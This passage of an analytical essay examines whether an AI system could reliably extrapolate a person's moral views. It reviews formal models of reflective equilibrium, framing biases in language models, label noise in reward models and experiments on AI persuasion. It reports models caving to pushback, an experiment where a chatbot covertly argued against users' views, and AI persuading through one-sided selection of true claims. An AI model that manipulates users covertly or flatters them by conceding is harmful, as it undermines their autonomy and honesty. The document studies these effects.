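- Account is how well the theory fits the commitments. It equals 1 − (d/N)², where d increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the person has not yet accepted.
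- Systematicity is how much the theory implies with few principles. It equals 1 − ((p − 1)/k)², where p is the number of principles and k is the number of sentences the theory settles, including the principles themselves.
- Faithfulness is how far the person has kept her initial commitments. It equals 1 − (e/N)², where e is the number she has reversed or dropped. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

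The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

Z = w₁ × account + w₂ × systematicity + w₃ × faithfulness

The simulated person first picks the theory that gives the highest score with her current commitments. She then picks the commitments that give the highest score with that theory, and alternates between the two steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always stops. She makes a change only if it raises the score, so she can never return to a combination of theory and commitments she has left, and there are finitely many combinations. The proof works only because the sentences, arguments and weights never change.

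### A trolley example

Freivogel illustrates the model with four sentences based on a 2008 article in which Thomson gave up her earlier view that a bystander may divert the trolley.

- Judge: a judge may not have an innocent person convicted and put to death, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
- Switch: a bystander may divert the trolley so that one person dies instead of five.
- Push: a bystander must not shove a man in front of the trolley to save five.
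- Strict principle: one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

The strict principle implies Judge and Push but contradicts Switch. Suppose a person starts by accepting Judge, Switch and Push, and the weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

Her first step is to choose a theory. The strict principle contradicts one of her commitments, and she has not yet accepted the principle itself, so d = 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 and account is 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894. Systematicity is 1 because there is only one principle, and faithfulness is 1 because her commitments have not changed. The score is therefore

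Z = 0.55 × 0.894 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.942

She could instead treat her three verdicts as three separate principles. These fit her commitments better (0.994), but systematicity falls to 0.75 and the total score to 0.909, so she chooses the strict principle.

Next, she revises her commitments. If she accepts the strict principle and rejects Switch, faithfulness falls slightly but account rises to 1, for a total score of 0.994. Accepting the principle while keeping Switch would score only 0.966, so she gives up Switch. No further change improves the score.

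Suppose the same person had judged Push first and therefore initially condemned the diversion. The strict principle fits all three of her verdicts, so she adopts it at once. Both orders lead to the same end point, so reflection has cancelled the order effect.

This result depends on the weights. Freivogel also ran his simulations with weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, which make systematicity less important and faithfulness more important. With these weights, the person who started by approving of the diversion keeps her three verdicts as principles and rejects the strict principle. Her final score is 0.975, and switching to the strict principle would lower it to 0.9725. The person who started by condemning the diversion still adopts the strict principle, so the order effect is permanent.

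The result also depends on which principles are available. Suppose the list includes a fifth sentence, similar to the Doctrine of Double Effect, saying that killing one person to save five is permissible if the death is a side effect but not if it is a means. This principle implies Judge, Switch and Push. Someone who starts with those three verdicts adopts it, while someone who starts by condemning the diversion adopts the strict principle. Each reaches the maximum score of 1, so neither has any reason to change their view.

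| Principles on the list | Weights | Final verdict if she first approved of diverting | Final verdict if she first condemned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict only | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Condemns | Condemns |
| Strict only | 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | Approves | Condemns |
| Strict and side-effect | Either set | Approves | Condemns |

Defenders of reflective equilibrium say that someone who knows about order effects can compensate for them. She might, for example, discard her verdict on Switch because it depends on the order. If only the strict principle is available, she then condemns the diversion with either set of weights. If both principles are available, they fit her remaining verdicts equally well and the model picks one at random, so discarding the verdict removes the influence of order without settling whether the diversion is permissible. A real person would have other judgments and arguments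 that might break the tie, though presentation could affect some of those too.

### Simulations with random starting points

Freivogel ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each linking seven sentences that had no content. For each set, he tried two random starting points. He counted only "full" equilibria, which have the highest possible score and a theory that implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the model reached at least one full equilibrium from 13,621 of the 26,000 starting points, and exactly one from 77 percent of those. It reached more than one from the others because two options tied at some step and the model could take either.

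In 2,444 pairs, each start led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two starts reached the same one in 648 of those pairs, or 27 percent. But reflection brought many of the other pairs closer together. The table shows how the results vary with the weights. Two sets of commitments are compatible if a person could hold both without contradiction.

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Single starts with one end point | Pairs with the same end point | Compatible pairs, before and after |
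|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% → 57% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% → 23% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% → 30% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7% → 31% |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% → 31% |

Few pairs were compatible at first, partly because random commitments often contradict themselves, but agreement increased under every set of weights. Freivogel thinks systematicity is the main reason, because it rules out theories that merely list a person's existing opinions. He concludes that the method can justify several views, but not every view.

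He also tried all 2,186 possible starting points on each of 30 sets of arguments. Reflection greatly reduced the number of overall views. In a typical set, 870 starts reached a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different end points. Yet in every set, for each of the seven sentences, some starts led to accepting it and others to rejecting it. That is a worse result for an extrapolating system than for the method's defenders, because the system needs an answer to a particular question.

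Random starting points probably exaggerate the problem. A change of wording or order alters only a few of a person's judgments, and Freivogel found that similar starting points tended to lead to similar end points. He does not report how often two starting points that differ in a single verdict lead to the same end point. That figure matters most for framing and order effects, and the same software could calculate it.

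It is also unclear how the results would change for realistic topics. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the model and found that its behaviour depends crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. They draw no general conclusion about how well any version performs. Freivogel mentions an informal application of reflective equilibrium that involves more than a hundred elements, and he expects larger topics to produce more ties and more end points. But his simulated people can't hold some commitments more firmly than others, discuss their views or discover new arguments. Firmness could matter a good deal for trolley cases, because if people hold their verdict on Push more firmly than their verdict on Switch, they may give up the Switch verdict more readily, whichever case they judged first.

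### Considering cases one at a time

The simulated people in these experiments consider all the sentences at once, so the order of cases can matter only by changing their starting commitments. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models people who consider cases one by one.

Each case in their model is a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. Suppose a person's principle covers every case that differs from YYYN in at most one feature, but she has an intuition that it should also cover NYYY. She can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, raise the limit or move the centre. Moving the centre to either NYYN or YYYY would cover NYYY, but only the second would also cover YYYY. Two people who resolve the conflict differently will therefore classify some later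 cases differently.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people. When members started with different principles, they usually reached close to ten different equilibria. When they started with the same principle, they diverged more if they had more intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and the principle was another chance to choose different repairs. The groups converged well only when their members also shared the same habits for resolving conflicts, ranked the features the same way, had the same number of intuitions and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to meet all these conditions.

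This model probably overstates how much order affects people's final verdicts. Once a simulated person has accepted or rejected a case, she can never reconsider it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule to guarantee that everyone reaches an equilibrium, but it also makes the influence of early cases permanent. Wiegmann and colleagues' computer program similarly locked participants' answers. Someone using the method properly could reconsider Switch after judging Push. Real reflection probably falls between the two models, since people can revisit old verdicts but can't consider everything at once.

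### Discussion and competing frames

Experiments on political opinion suggest that hearing the other side does more to reduce framing effects than thinking alone. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read an article about campaign finance reform that emphasised either free speech or the influence of special interests. Some participants then discussed the issue. The framing effect persisted when everyone in a conversation had read the same version, but disappeared when the conversation included people who had read the other version.

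The two articles raised different considerations rather than just describing the same facts in different words. Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) is closer to the framing studies in moral psychology because it used equivalent wordings, including those of the disease problem. Seeing the opposite wording, or talking in a group whose members had seen different wordings, often reduced or eliminated the effect.

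These results are encouraging, but a smaller gap between groups doesn't show that anyone has reached a settled view. People in a mixed group may just compromise. The gap between wordings also almost disappeared in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second disease-type problem, apparently because people's answers to the first problem still influenced their answers to the second.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and Druckman found that competing frames cancelled out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the frames, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who processed the information more deliberately gave more weight to what they had heard first. These were policy questions, and even the deliberate thinkers were far from ideal reflection. But if careful thinkers tend to build on their first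 impressions, longer reflection could preserve an order effect that would otherwise have faded.

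## Do the AI models that would do the predicting show the same effects?

Anyone building an extrapolating system today would probably base it on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Framing could affect such a model's predictions in two ways. Suppose Fred would choose the certain option after reading "saved" and the gamble after reading "die". A model that predicts both choices is right about Fred. But the model might also give conflicting predictions when an engineer asks whether Fred would approve of the certain option and when the engineer asks whether he would oppose it. That is a fault in the model, because nothing about Fred or what he has read has changed.

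Most experiments have tested the models' own answers, which often depend on the form of the question.

### Saying no and doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked language models to emulate people's decisions in realistic dilemmas or to advise on them. In the first of four studies, they compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 cases. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

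In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger preference for inaction, or omission bias, than people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a similar pattern in questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

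Omission bias is not necessarily a framing effect, since acting and not acting can differ in fact. The second bias, a tendency to answer "no" however the question is put, clearly is a framing effect. Most of the models showed it, so asking about the opposite course reversed their advice. Cheung and colleagues found this in a study with 474 people and again in one with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" In the Reddit cases, according to 404 Media, the form of the question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

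The last study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that the biases come from training a model to be a helpful assistant, not from learning to predict text. If so, an ordinary chatbot is a poor choice for predicting Fred.

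### What "no" is hiding

A model that answers "no" to both questions might be biased towards the word "no", towards the answer in a certain position, or towards rejecting proposals. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities in ten later models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang asked 1.35 million questions about 20 dilemmas, varying whether the model had to approve or oppose a course of action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were words or neutral labels such as A and B.

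The largest bias was in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. When "yes" was printed first, it endorsed the course with the better overall outcome 91 percentage points less often if endorsing it required a "yes" than if it required a "no". Huang attributes 70 of those points to the word and 21 to its position, though some of the planned data for this model are missing. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no bias in the ordinary yes-no test. With neutral labels, however, it leaned strongly towards the affirmative answer, whether the question was about approving or opposing, so the yes-no test alone would not have revealed this bias.

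The bias was largest in dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with the formula

probability of endorsing = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, from −1 to 1, which Huang measured separately with graded ratings. The form of the question pushes the answer up or down by m, and s is larger for a model whose answers change more gradually as its stance changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), it endorses the act 73 percent of the time under one form and 27 percent under the other. If it clearly favours the act (θ = 0.8), it endorses it 99 and 95 percent of the time. The same push changes the endorsement rate by 46 percentage points in the first case and 4 in the second, so a test made up of dilemmas on which a model has a clear stance would make a susceptible model look robust.

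More reasoning reduced the largest word and position effects, but not every effect in every model. With the most reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna's lean towards the affirmative fell by about half. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting was among the least biased, with every component of its bias small. All 23 combinations of model and setting still showed at least one measurable bias.

Letting the models answer in their own words worked better. A second model classified each decision, and classifiers from two companies agreed 99.3 percent of the time. The decisions also matched the graded ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Much of the yes-no problem therefore seems to come from how researchers collect the answer. But Huang never changed the text of the dilemmas, so free answers may not reduce framing effects caused by the description.

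### Rewording the question and the story

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put trolley questions to four older OpenAI models. GPT-4o said yes 14 percent of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99 percent of the time when asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. The advice framing seems to have triggered a safety response rather than a different moral verdict, since 69 percent of the replies to the first question were refusals or gave no clear answer.

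A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, endorsed pushing the man off the footbridge 7 percent of the time when asked "Should I?" and 92 percent when asked whether it was permissible. These answers don't necessarily contradict each other either, since one can think an act permissible without advising it. It is also unclear whether the model had a verdict at all, because it answered "yes" to diverting the trolley even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

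Himmelreich also found by accident that the share of yes answers GPT-4o gave to an identical question had fallen from 30 to 14 percent in nine days. The share was stable within each session, so the drop was not the kind of fluctuation that people's answers show from week to week. He suspects that OpenAI had changed the software around the model. A system built on such a model could change its prediction about Fred overnight for reasons unrelated to him.

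Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured this kind of background noise before testing rewordings. They gave four models 2,939 stories from the same Reddit forum and five possible verdicts on who was at fault. Minor edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is no more than the 8.3 percent that differed when nothing had changed. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 percent.

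As with the "you" and "John" versions of the trolley case, some of these changes may be reasonable, because a first-person account can reveal something about the narrator's attitude that a neutral retelling leaves out. That reason doesn't apply to the 22.8 percent of verdicts on unaltered stories that changed when the researchers asked the model to explain itself before giving a verdict instead of afterwards. Models designed to reason at length were not much steadier, and changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the researchers varied the instructions.

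Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about the models' moral views do not hold when the labels change. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), inducing an emotion reversed up to 20 percent of yes-or-no verdicts, and weaker models were more susceptible.

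These results don't show that models are generally more malleable than people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) calls it unsettled whether order and wording affect models more than humans. Researchers have also usually studied a different kind of order, varying which answer or option comes first within a question rather than which case the model judges first. Huang, for instance, asked every question in a fresh conversation, so a verdict on Push could not have influenced a later verdict on Switch.

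### Swapped answers in people and models

Experimenters can run a rough version of a choice blindness test on a language model by telling it that it gave an answer it did not give. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested fifteen models this way and ran a similar experiment on people. The task in both was to judge which of two AI replies to a user was better, not to state a moral view.

The 50 human participants each compared 20 pairs of replies online. On four trials, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and they had to justify the choice. They reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, compared with about 40 percent in the Swedish moral survey. Their preferences were probably weak, since they agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

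Only some of the other 91 percent of cases show people confabulating reasons. In 21 percent of all swapped trials, the reasons fitted the reply on the screen, as when someone praised a list of steps that only the swapped reply contained. In 34.5 percent, they fitted the reply the person had originally chosen, and in 35.5 percent they were too vague to tell. Wu thinks that people who cited the original had detected the swap implicitly, but they may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Nine participants reported no swaps at the time but described the manipulation afterwards, as did some of the participants in Tübingen.

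In Wu's experiment on models, each model chose one of two replies and explained why. Wu then congratulated it on preferring the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 percent of the time.

The models had an advantage over the people because their original answers and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first give a choice without reasons, acceptance of the false attributions rose significantly in four of them. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, even though the original choice was still in the conversation. Six models still detected nearly every false attribution. Some models therefore seem to rely on comparing the claim with their earlier reasons, while others seem to check it more thoroughly.

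Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, but said the other was much better and asked it to reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable data, the median rate of giving in was 91 percent. Nobody misled the models about their answers, so this is not choice blindness, and changing one's mind about two similar replies can be sensible. But a system that used such a model to simulate Fred discussing his views might have him concede points that the real Fred would defend.

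All fifteen models predate the current generation, so the rates may no longer hold. We also can't infer from Wu's results how often a model would accept a reversed position on euthanasia.

### How wrong labels can go unnoticed

Developers use comparisons like those in Wu's experiment to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to score the chosen replies higher. The chatbot then learns to produce replies with high scores.

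The reward model treats the gap between two scores, called the margin, as a measure of how likely people are to prefer the first reply:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

Suppose people would prefer the first of two replies 95 percent of the time. The margin between their scores should then be ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If 10 percent of labels are swapped at random, the first reply wins only 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 5 = 86 percent of the time in the training data, and the margin that fits the data falls to 1.82. The usual accuracy test would miss this change because it checks only which reply scores higher, and the first still does.

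Wu swapped labels in a standard set of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the altered set. The table compares the invented pair with the drop in accuracy of Wu's smaller reward model.

| Labels swapped | Margin in the example | Accuracy lost in Wu's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.94 | – |
| 10% | 1.82 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 1.21 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.75 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

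The smaller model's average margin halved when about 16 percent of labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at 33 percent. Swapping the closest 30 percent of pairs did far more damage than swapping the clearest 30 percent, which is worrying because people's preferences are weakest on close calls.

Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. With half the labels swapped, their picks were no better than random, which is unavoidable when the labels are pure noise. But the scores the models gave their picks kept rising as they had more replies to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress.

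The link to choice blindness is weaker than Wu suggests. The 91 percent shows that people would be unlikely to notice if a software fault swapped their choices. It is not an error rate for labels, because ordinary training systems record a person's choice when she makes it and don't swap it afterwards. Wu mentions a scoring bug in a widely used data set that changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples and went unnoticed for months.

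Framing could be a more serious source of error than random swaps. If everyone who labels moral questions reads the same wording, it pushes their answers in the same direction. Answers to test questions with that wording would be shifted in the same way, and the reward model could pass the test by learning that shift.

### Predicting people's moral judgments

Models can closely match people's average moral ratings. Dillion and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios and people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by altering a few letters or words in each. Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him", and in a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, "wrongfully" became "rightfully".

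The 374 human participants rated either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). People's average ratings differed by 2.2 points between the two versions, while GPT-4o-mini's differed by only 0.4. It rated the two prisoner campaigns 3.86 and 3.81, whereas people rated them 2.6 and −1.35. Centaur came closer to people, with a difference of 1.25 points, but did no better than the version of Llama it was built from. Across the four models tested, correlations with people's ratings were at least 0.97 for the original scenarios but only 0.46 to 0.64 for the altered ones.

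This is the reverse of a framing effect, because the facts changed and the models' ratings barely did. The same system could have both faults, reacting to the word "no" but overlooking the word "rightfully". But the contrast between the correlations exaggerates the problem. People clearly approved or disapproved of every original scenario, so a model could get a high correlation just by telling good acts from bad ones. The altered scenarios were often strange, and people disagreed about them. The models were also small or old by current standards, and newer ones may handle such sentences better.

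To reproduce a framing effect, a model must predict a difference between groups as well as an average. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments, but only 46 to 63 percent of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. The asymmetry between Switch and Push is an interaction because the effect of order depends on the case. GPT-4's effects were also often larger than people's, and it sometimes produced effects not found in the original experiments, so a system with these faults would overestimate how easily Fred's judgments can be changed.

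*A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 replicated "the moral framing effect", but the term there refers to judging cases like Push differently from cases like Switch, which is not a framing effect in the sense used here.

A model can also reproduce the results of a famous experiment because its training data described them. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), some classic psychological effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and a one-sentence persona could remove, weaken or reverse an effect. A model that gives the usual answers to the disease problem may be recalling Tversky and Kahneman's results, which would not help it with a dilemma nobody has studied.

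Even perfect knowledge of group results reveals little about an individual. Someone who predicted the majority answer to each wording of the original disease problem would be right about three quarters of the time while knowing nothing about the participants. She would also predict that everyone changes sides with the wording, when as few as half may do so. Keswani and colleagues predicted individuals' choices about kidney patients, but they did not vary the wording, so their results don't show whether a model can identify the people whose choices would change with it.

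## How much could an extrapolating system's own choices decide the conclusion?

Suppose a model could predict exactly what Fred would conclude after any wording of a question, any order of cases and any amount of reflection. It would produce a prediction for each combination, and someone would still have to pick the one that counts as his view. The system's influence over the conclusion depends on how much the predictions differ and on how many of the choices about wording, order and reflection Fred's own values leave open.

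### The choices a designer has to make

Even for a single person, the designer of an extrapolating system has to settle at least these things:

- The wording of the first questions. Fred's starting judgments may differ between "saved" and "die".
- The order of cases and arguments. He may judge Switch before or after Push, and hear the case for a principle before or after the case against it.
- The considerations he sees. The arguments about killing one person to save five fill many books, so the system has to select and summarise.
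- The point at which reflection stops. Fred could think for an hour, a year or a simulated thousand years.
- The person who approves the result. This could be Fred as he is now, Fred as he would be after reflecting, or someone else.

A system that serves many people also needs a rule for combining their wishes. Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates each person's wishes and then looks for agreement. A commenter in *CEV*, a forum discussion of the proposal, would rather combine the wishes first and extrapolate the result. The order can change the answer, as an invented example shows. Three people consider Loop, a case where the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the side track. All three think diverting the trolley is permissible only if one may cause a death as a side effect of saving more people and the man's death is such a side effect.

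| | May one cause a death as a side effect? | Is the death in Loop a side effect? | May the agent divert the trolley? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the system counts each person's own conclusion, two of the three oppose diverting the trolley. If it first combines their answers to the two underlying questions and then reasons from those, it concludes that diverting is permissible. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. The result depends on whether the system combines the three people's views before or after conclusions are drawn, even though none of them is confused or changed their judgments with the presentation.

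### When a change of order flips a majority

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, 46 percent of participants gave Drop and Switch the same moral rating when Switch came first, and 70 percent did when Drop came first. If equal ratings count as agreement that the two acts are morally equivalent, a system that asked these people and followed the majority would reject that claim in the first order and accept it in the second.

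For Push and Switch, 24 percent of people accepted the claim in one order and 45 percent in the other. This 21-point gap is almost as large as the 24-point gap in the previous case, but most people rejected the claim in both orders. The choice of order therefore determined the majority verdict in the previous case but not for Push and Switch.

Each percentage comes from about 340 people, so the 46 percent could plausibly be from 41 to 51, and the 45 percent from 40 to 50. With a larger sample, the first majority might not flip, or the second might flip too.

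If m is the average of the two percentages and s is the gap between them, the majority flips when m is less than s/2 away from 50. A ten-point gap flips a majority only if average support is within five points of 50. A gap of more than fifty points always flips it, because two percentages that far apart can't both be on the same side of 50. The table applies this rule to results from earlier sections. The last column, explained below, concerns how much of the gap would have to remain after further reflection.

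| Judgment | Support under each presentation | Average | Half the gap | Majority flips? | Share of gap that must survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop and Switch are equivalent | 46% / 70% | 58 | 12 | Yes | 67% |
| Push and Switch are equivalent | 24% / 45% | 34.5 | 10.5 | No | – |
| Pushing is acceptable (ethicists, before or after the six-option case) | 32% / 55% | 43.5 | 11.5 | Yes | 57% |
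| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | 66% / 88% | 77 | 11 | No | – |
| Disease problem, 1981: choose the certain option | 22% / 72% | 47 | 25 | Yes | 12% |
| DeKay's problems with both halves stated: choose the certain option | 65% / 75% | 70 | 5 | No | – |

A designer might require more than a bare majority. With a threshold of 80 percent, none of the claims in the table that flipped would pass under either presentation, and neither would their opposites. But the claim about lying to a friend would now pass in one order and fail in the other. With a high threshold, the system's choice of presentation can decide questions on which most people agree, instead of questions that divide them. The threshold also lowers the stakes, because the choice then determines whether the system acts on a verdict, not which of two opposite verdicts it acts on. The choice stops mattering only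 where agreement is overwhelming under every presentation, as it might be in Arbital's example of people not wanting an AI to turn them into paperclips.

A system that serves one user can't rely on majorities. By the bounds used earlier for group data, the order of the cases decides whether Drop and Switch seem equivalent for between 24 and 84 percent of people. By choosing the order, the system could decide the answer for those people, at least at the start of reflection, but its choice wouldn't change anyone else's answer. The experiment doesn't show which people are affected.

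### How much of the shift has to survive

These figures describe judgments that people made within minutes. They show that a system's choices can change where reflection starts. Whether those choices also change where it ends depends on how much of the gap survives reflection, which no experiment has measured.

The system's choice of order can change the majority verdict only if enough of the order effect survives reflection. Suppose reflection draws the two groups towards their average and leaves a fraction r of the gap. For Drop and Switch, support for equivalence would end up at 58 − 12r percent in one order and 58 + 12r percent in the other. The lower figure stays below 50 only if r is greater than 8/12, or about 67 percent. If reflection removes more than a third of the gap, both orders produce a majority for equivalence and the choice no longer affects the verdict. For the original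 disease problem, reflection would have to remove 88 percent of the gap to have the same effect, because average support was so close to half.

The closest available measurements of how much of a shift in judgment lasts come from other kinds of influence. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments on altered answers, between a third and three fifths of the shift remained after a week. If order effects faded at a similar rate, the majority would stop flipping on Drop and Switch but would still flip on the disease problem. This comparison is limited because the effects are quite different and a week of ordinary life is not ideal reflection.

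Reflection may also move the groups towards something other than their average. In the 2015 study, participants told to reflect gave the two trolley cases the same rating less often than the others did. If longer reflection lowered support for the equivalence of Drop and Switch by eight points in both orders, the average would be exactly 50, and any remaining gap between the orders would change which side had the majority. The gap could also grow. In the trolley example based on Freivogel's model, a disagreement over one verdict led to two principles that would give different verdicts in many other cases.

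So the laboratory results are compatible with the system's choices having a large influence on the conclusion after ideal reflection, and with their having none. A designer can still use the results to identify which questions to worry about. Even a small order effect that survived reflection could change the conclusion where opinion is nearly even, but the effect would have to grow during reflection to matter where one side has a large majority under every presentation.

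### Choosing which considerations to show

Changes in wording and order don't change the facts of a case. Selecting arguments is a more powerful way to influence judgment, and AI systems already do it better than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, then had them discuss it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, the AI raised agreement by about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, while elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, raised it by about 8. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI.

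The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it made more factual claims. Its conversations contained about 37 checkable claims on average. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, the number fell to about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

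A system that honestly extrapolates Fred's values would not lie to him, but it could still tilt his conclusion using only true claims. If people are persuaded by the number of claims they hear, it could do this by giving him thirty points for one side and ten for the other. Giving both sides the same number is not obviously fair either, since one side may have more good arguments. Most people would want to hear the best case for each view, but few have an opinion about how much space each should get.

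These conversations show what selection can do when the persuader is trying to win, so they set a rough upper limit on what a careless but well-meaning system would do by accident. The topics were political and only partly moral. The researchers also compared hearing arguments for a position with hearing none, and the difference between hearing only one side and hearing only the other could be larger.

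A field experiment found a much smaller effect for persuasion in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for their ordinary tasks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a payment of $1,500 a month had moved 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be chance. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, which moved support by 21 points.

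The covert effect was smaller mainly because the subject seldom came up. Forty percent of the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, and the rest encountered it only a few times. But low exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations on the researchers' three-question scale. If the unexposed people didn't change their views at all, that is about 0.06 per exposed person, still only a sixth of the 0.36 that one open conversation produced. The covert chatbot mentioned the policy in passing, at most once per session, while the open one stayed on the subject. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade.

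The larger number is more relevant to an extrapolating system. The system can bring up trolleys itself, because its job is to work out Fred's view of them, and a simulated Fred can't leave the conversation. The open conversation also worked in both directions, moving people who had favoured a basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and people who had opposed it by 0.22, so a system could unsettle either starting view by choosing which side to argue.

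Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation wears off, so a system's conclusion can depend on when it chooses to stop. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months later. In the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a system recorded Fred's answer straight after the conversation, it would find a substantial change of mind, but almost none if it waited until the following year.

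It is hard to say which answer deserves more weight. The earlier answer was better informed if Fred's opinion drifted back because he forgot the arguments, but the later one was if he had thought of replies to them. We can't tell from the follow-up which happened, and it matters because a simulated Fred with a perfect memory would never drift back through forgetting.

### Can the person's approval serve as a check?

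One safeguard is to show the person the conclusion and ask whether they accept it. If Fred reads "you would condemn diverting the trolley" and protests, the extrapolation has probably gone wrong somewhere, but his agreement would be harder to interpret.

Choice blindness is the main reason to doubt that people's approval shows a system's conclusions about them are right. In the moral survey by Hall and colleagues, participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers presented as the ones they had given minutes before. As a hypothetical example of a similar correction rate, suppose a system reaches the wrong conclusion about 20 people in every 100, half of those 20 object, and everyone whose conclusion is right accepts it. Ninety people approve, and the conclusion is wrong for ten of them. The error rate is then about 11 percent among approved conclusions, down from 20 percent overall,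 so approval is useful but far from a guarantee.

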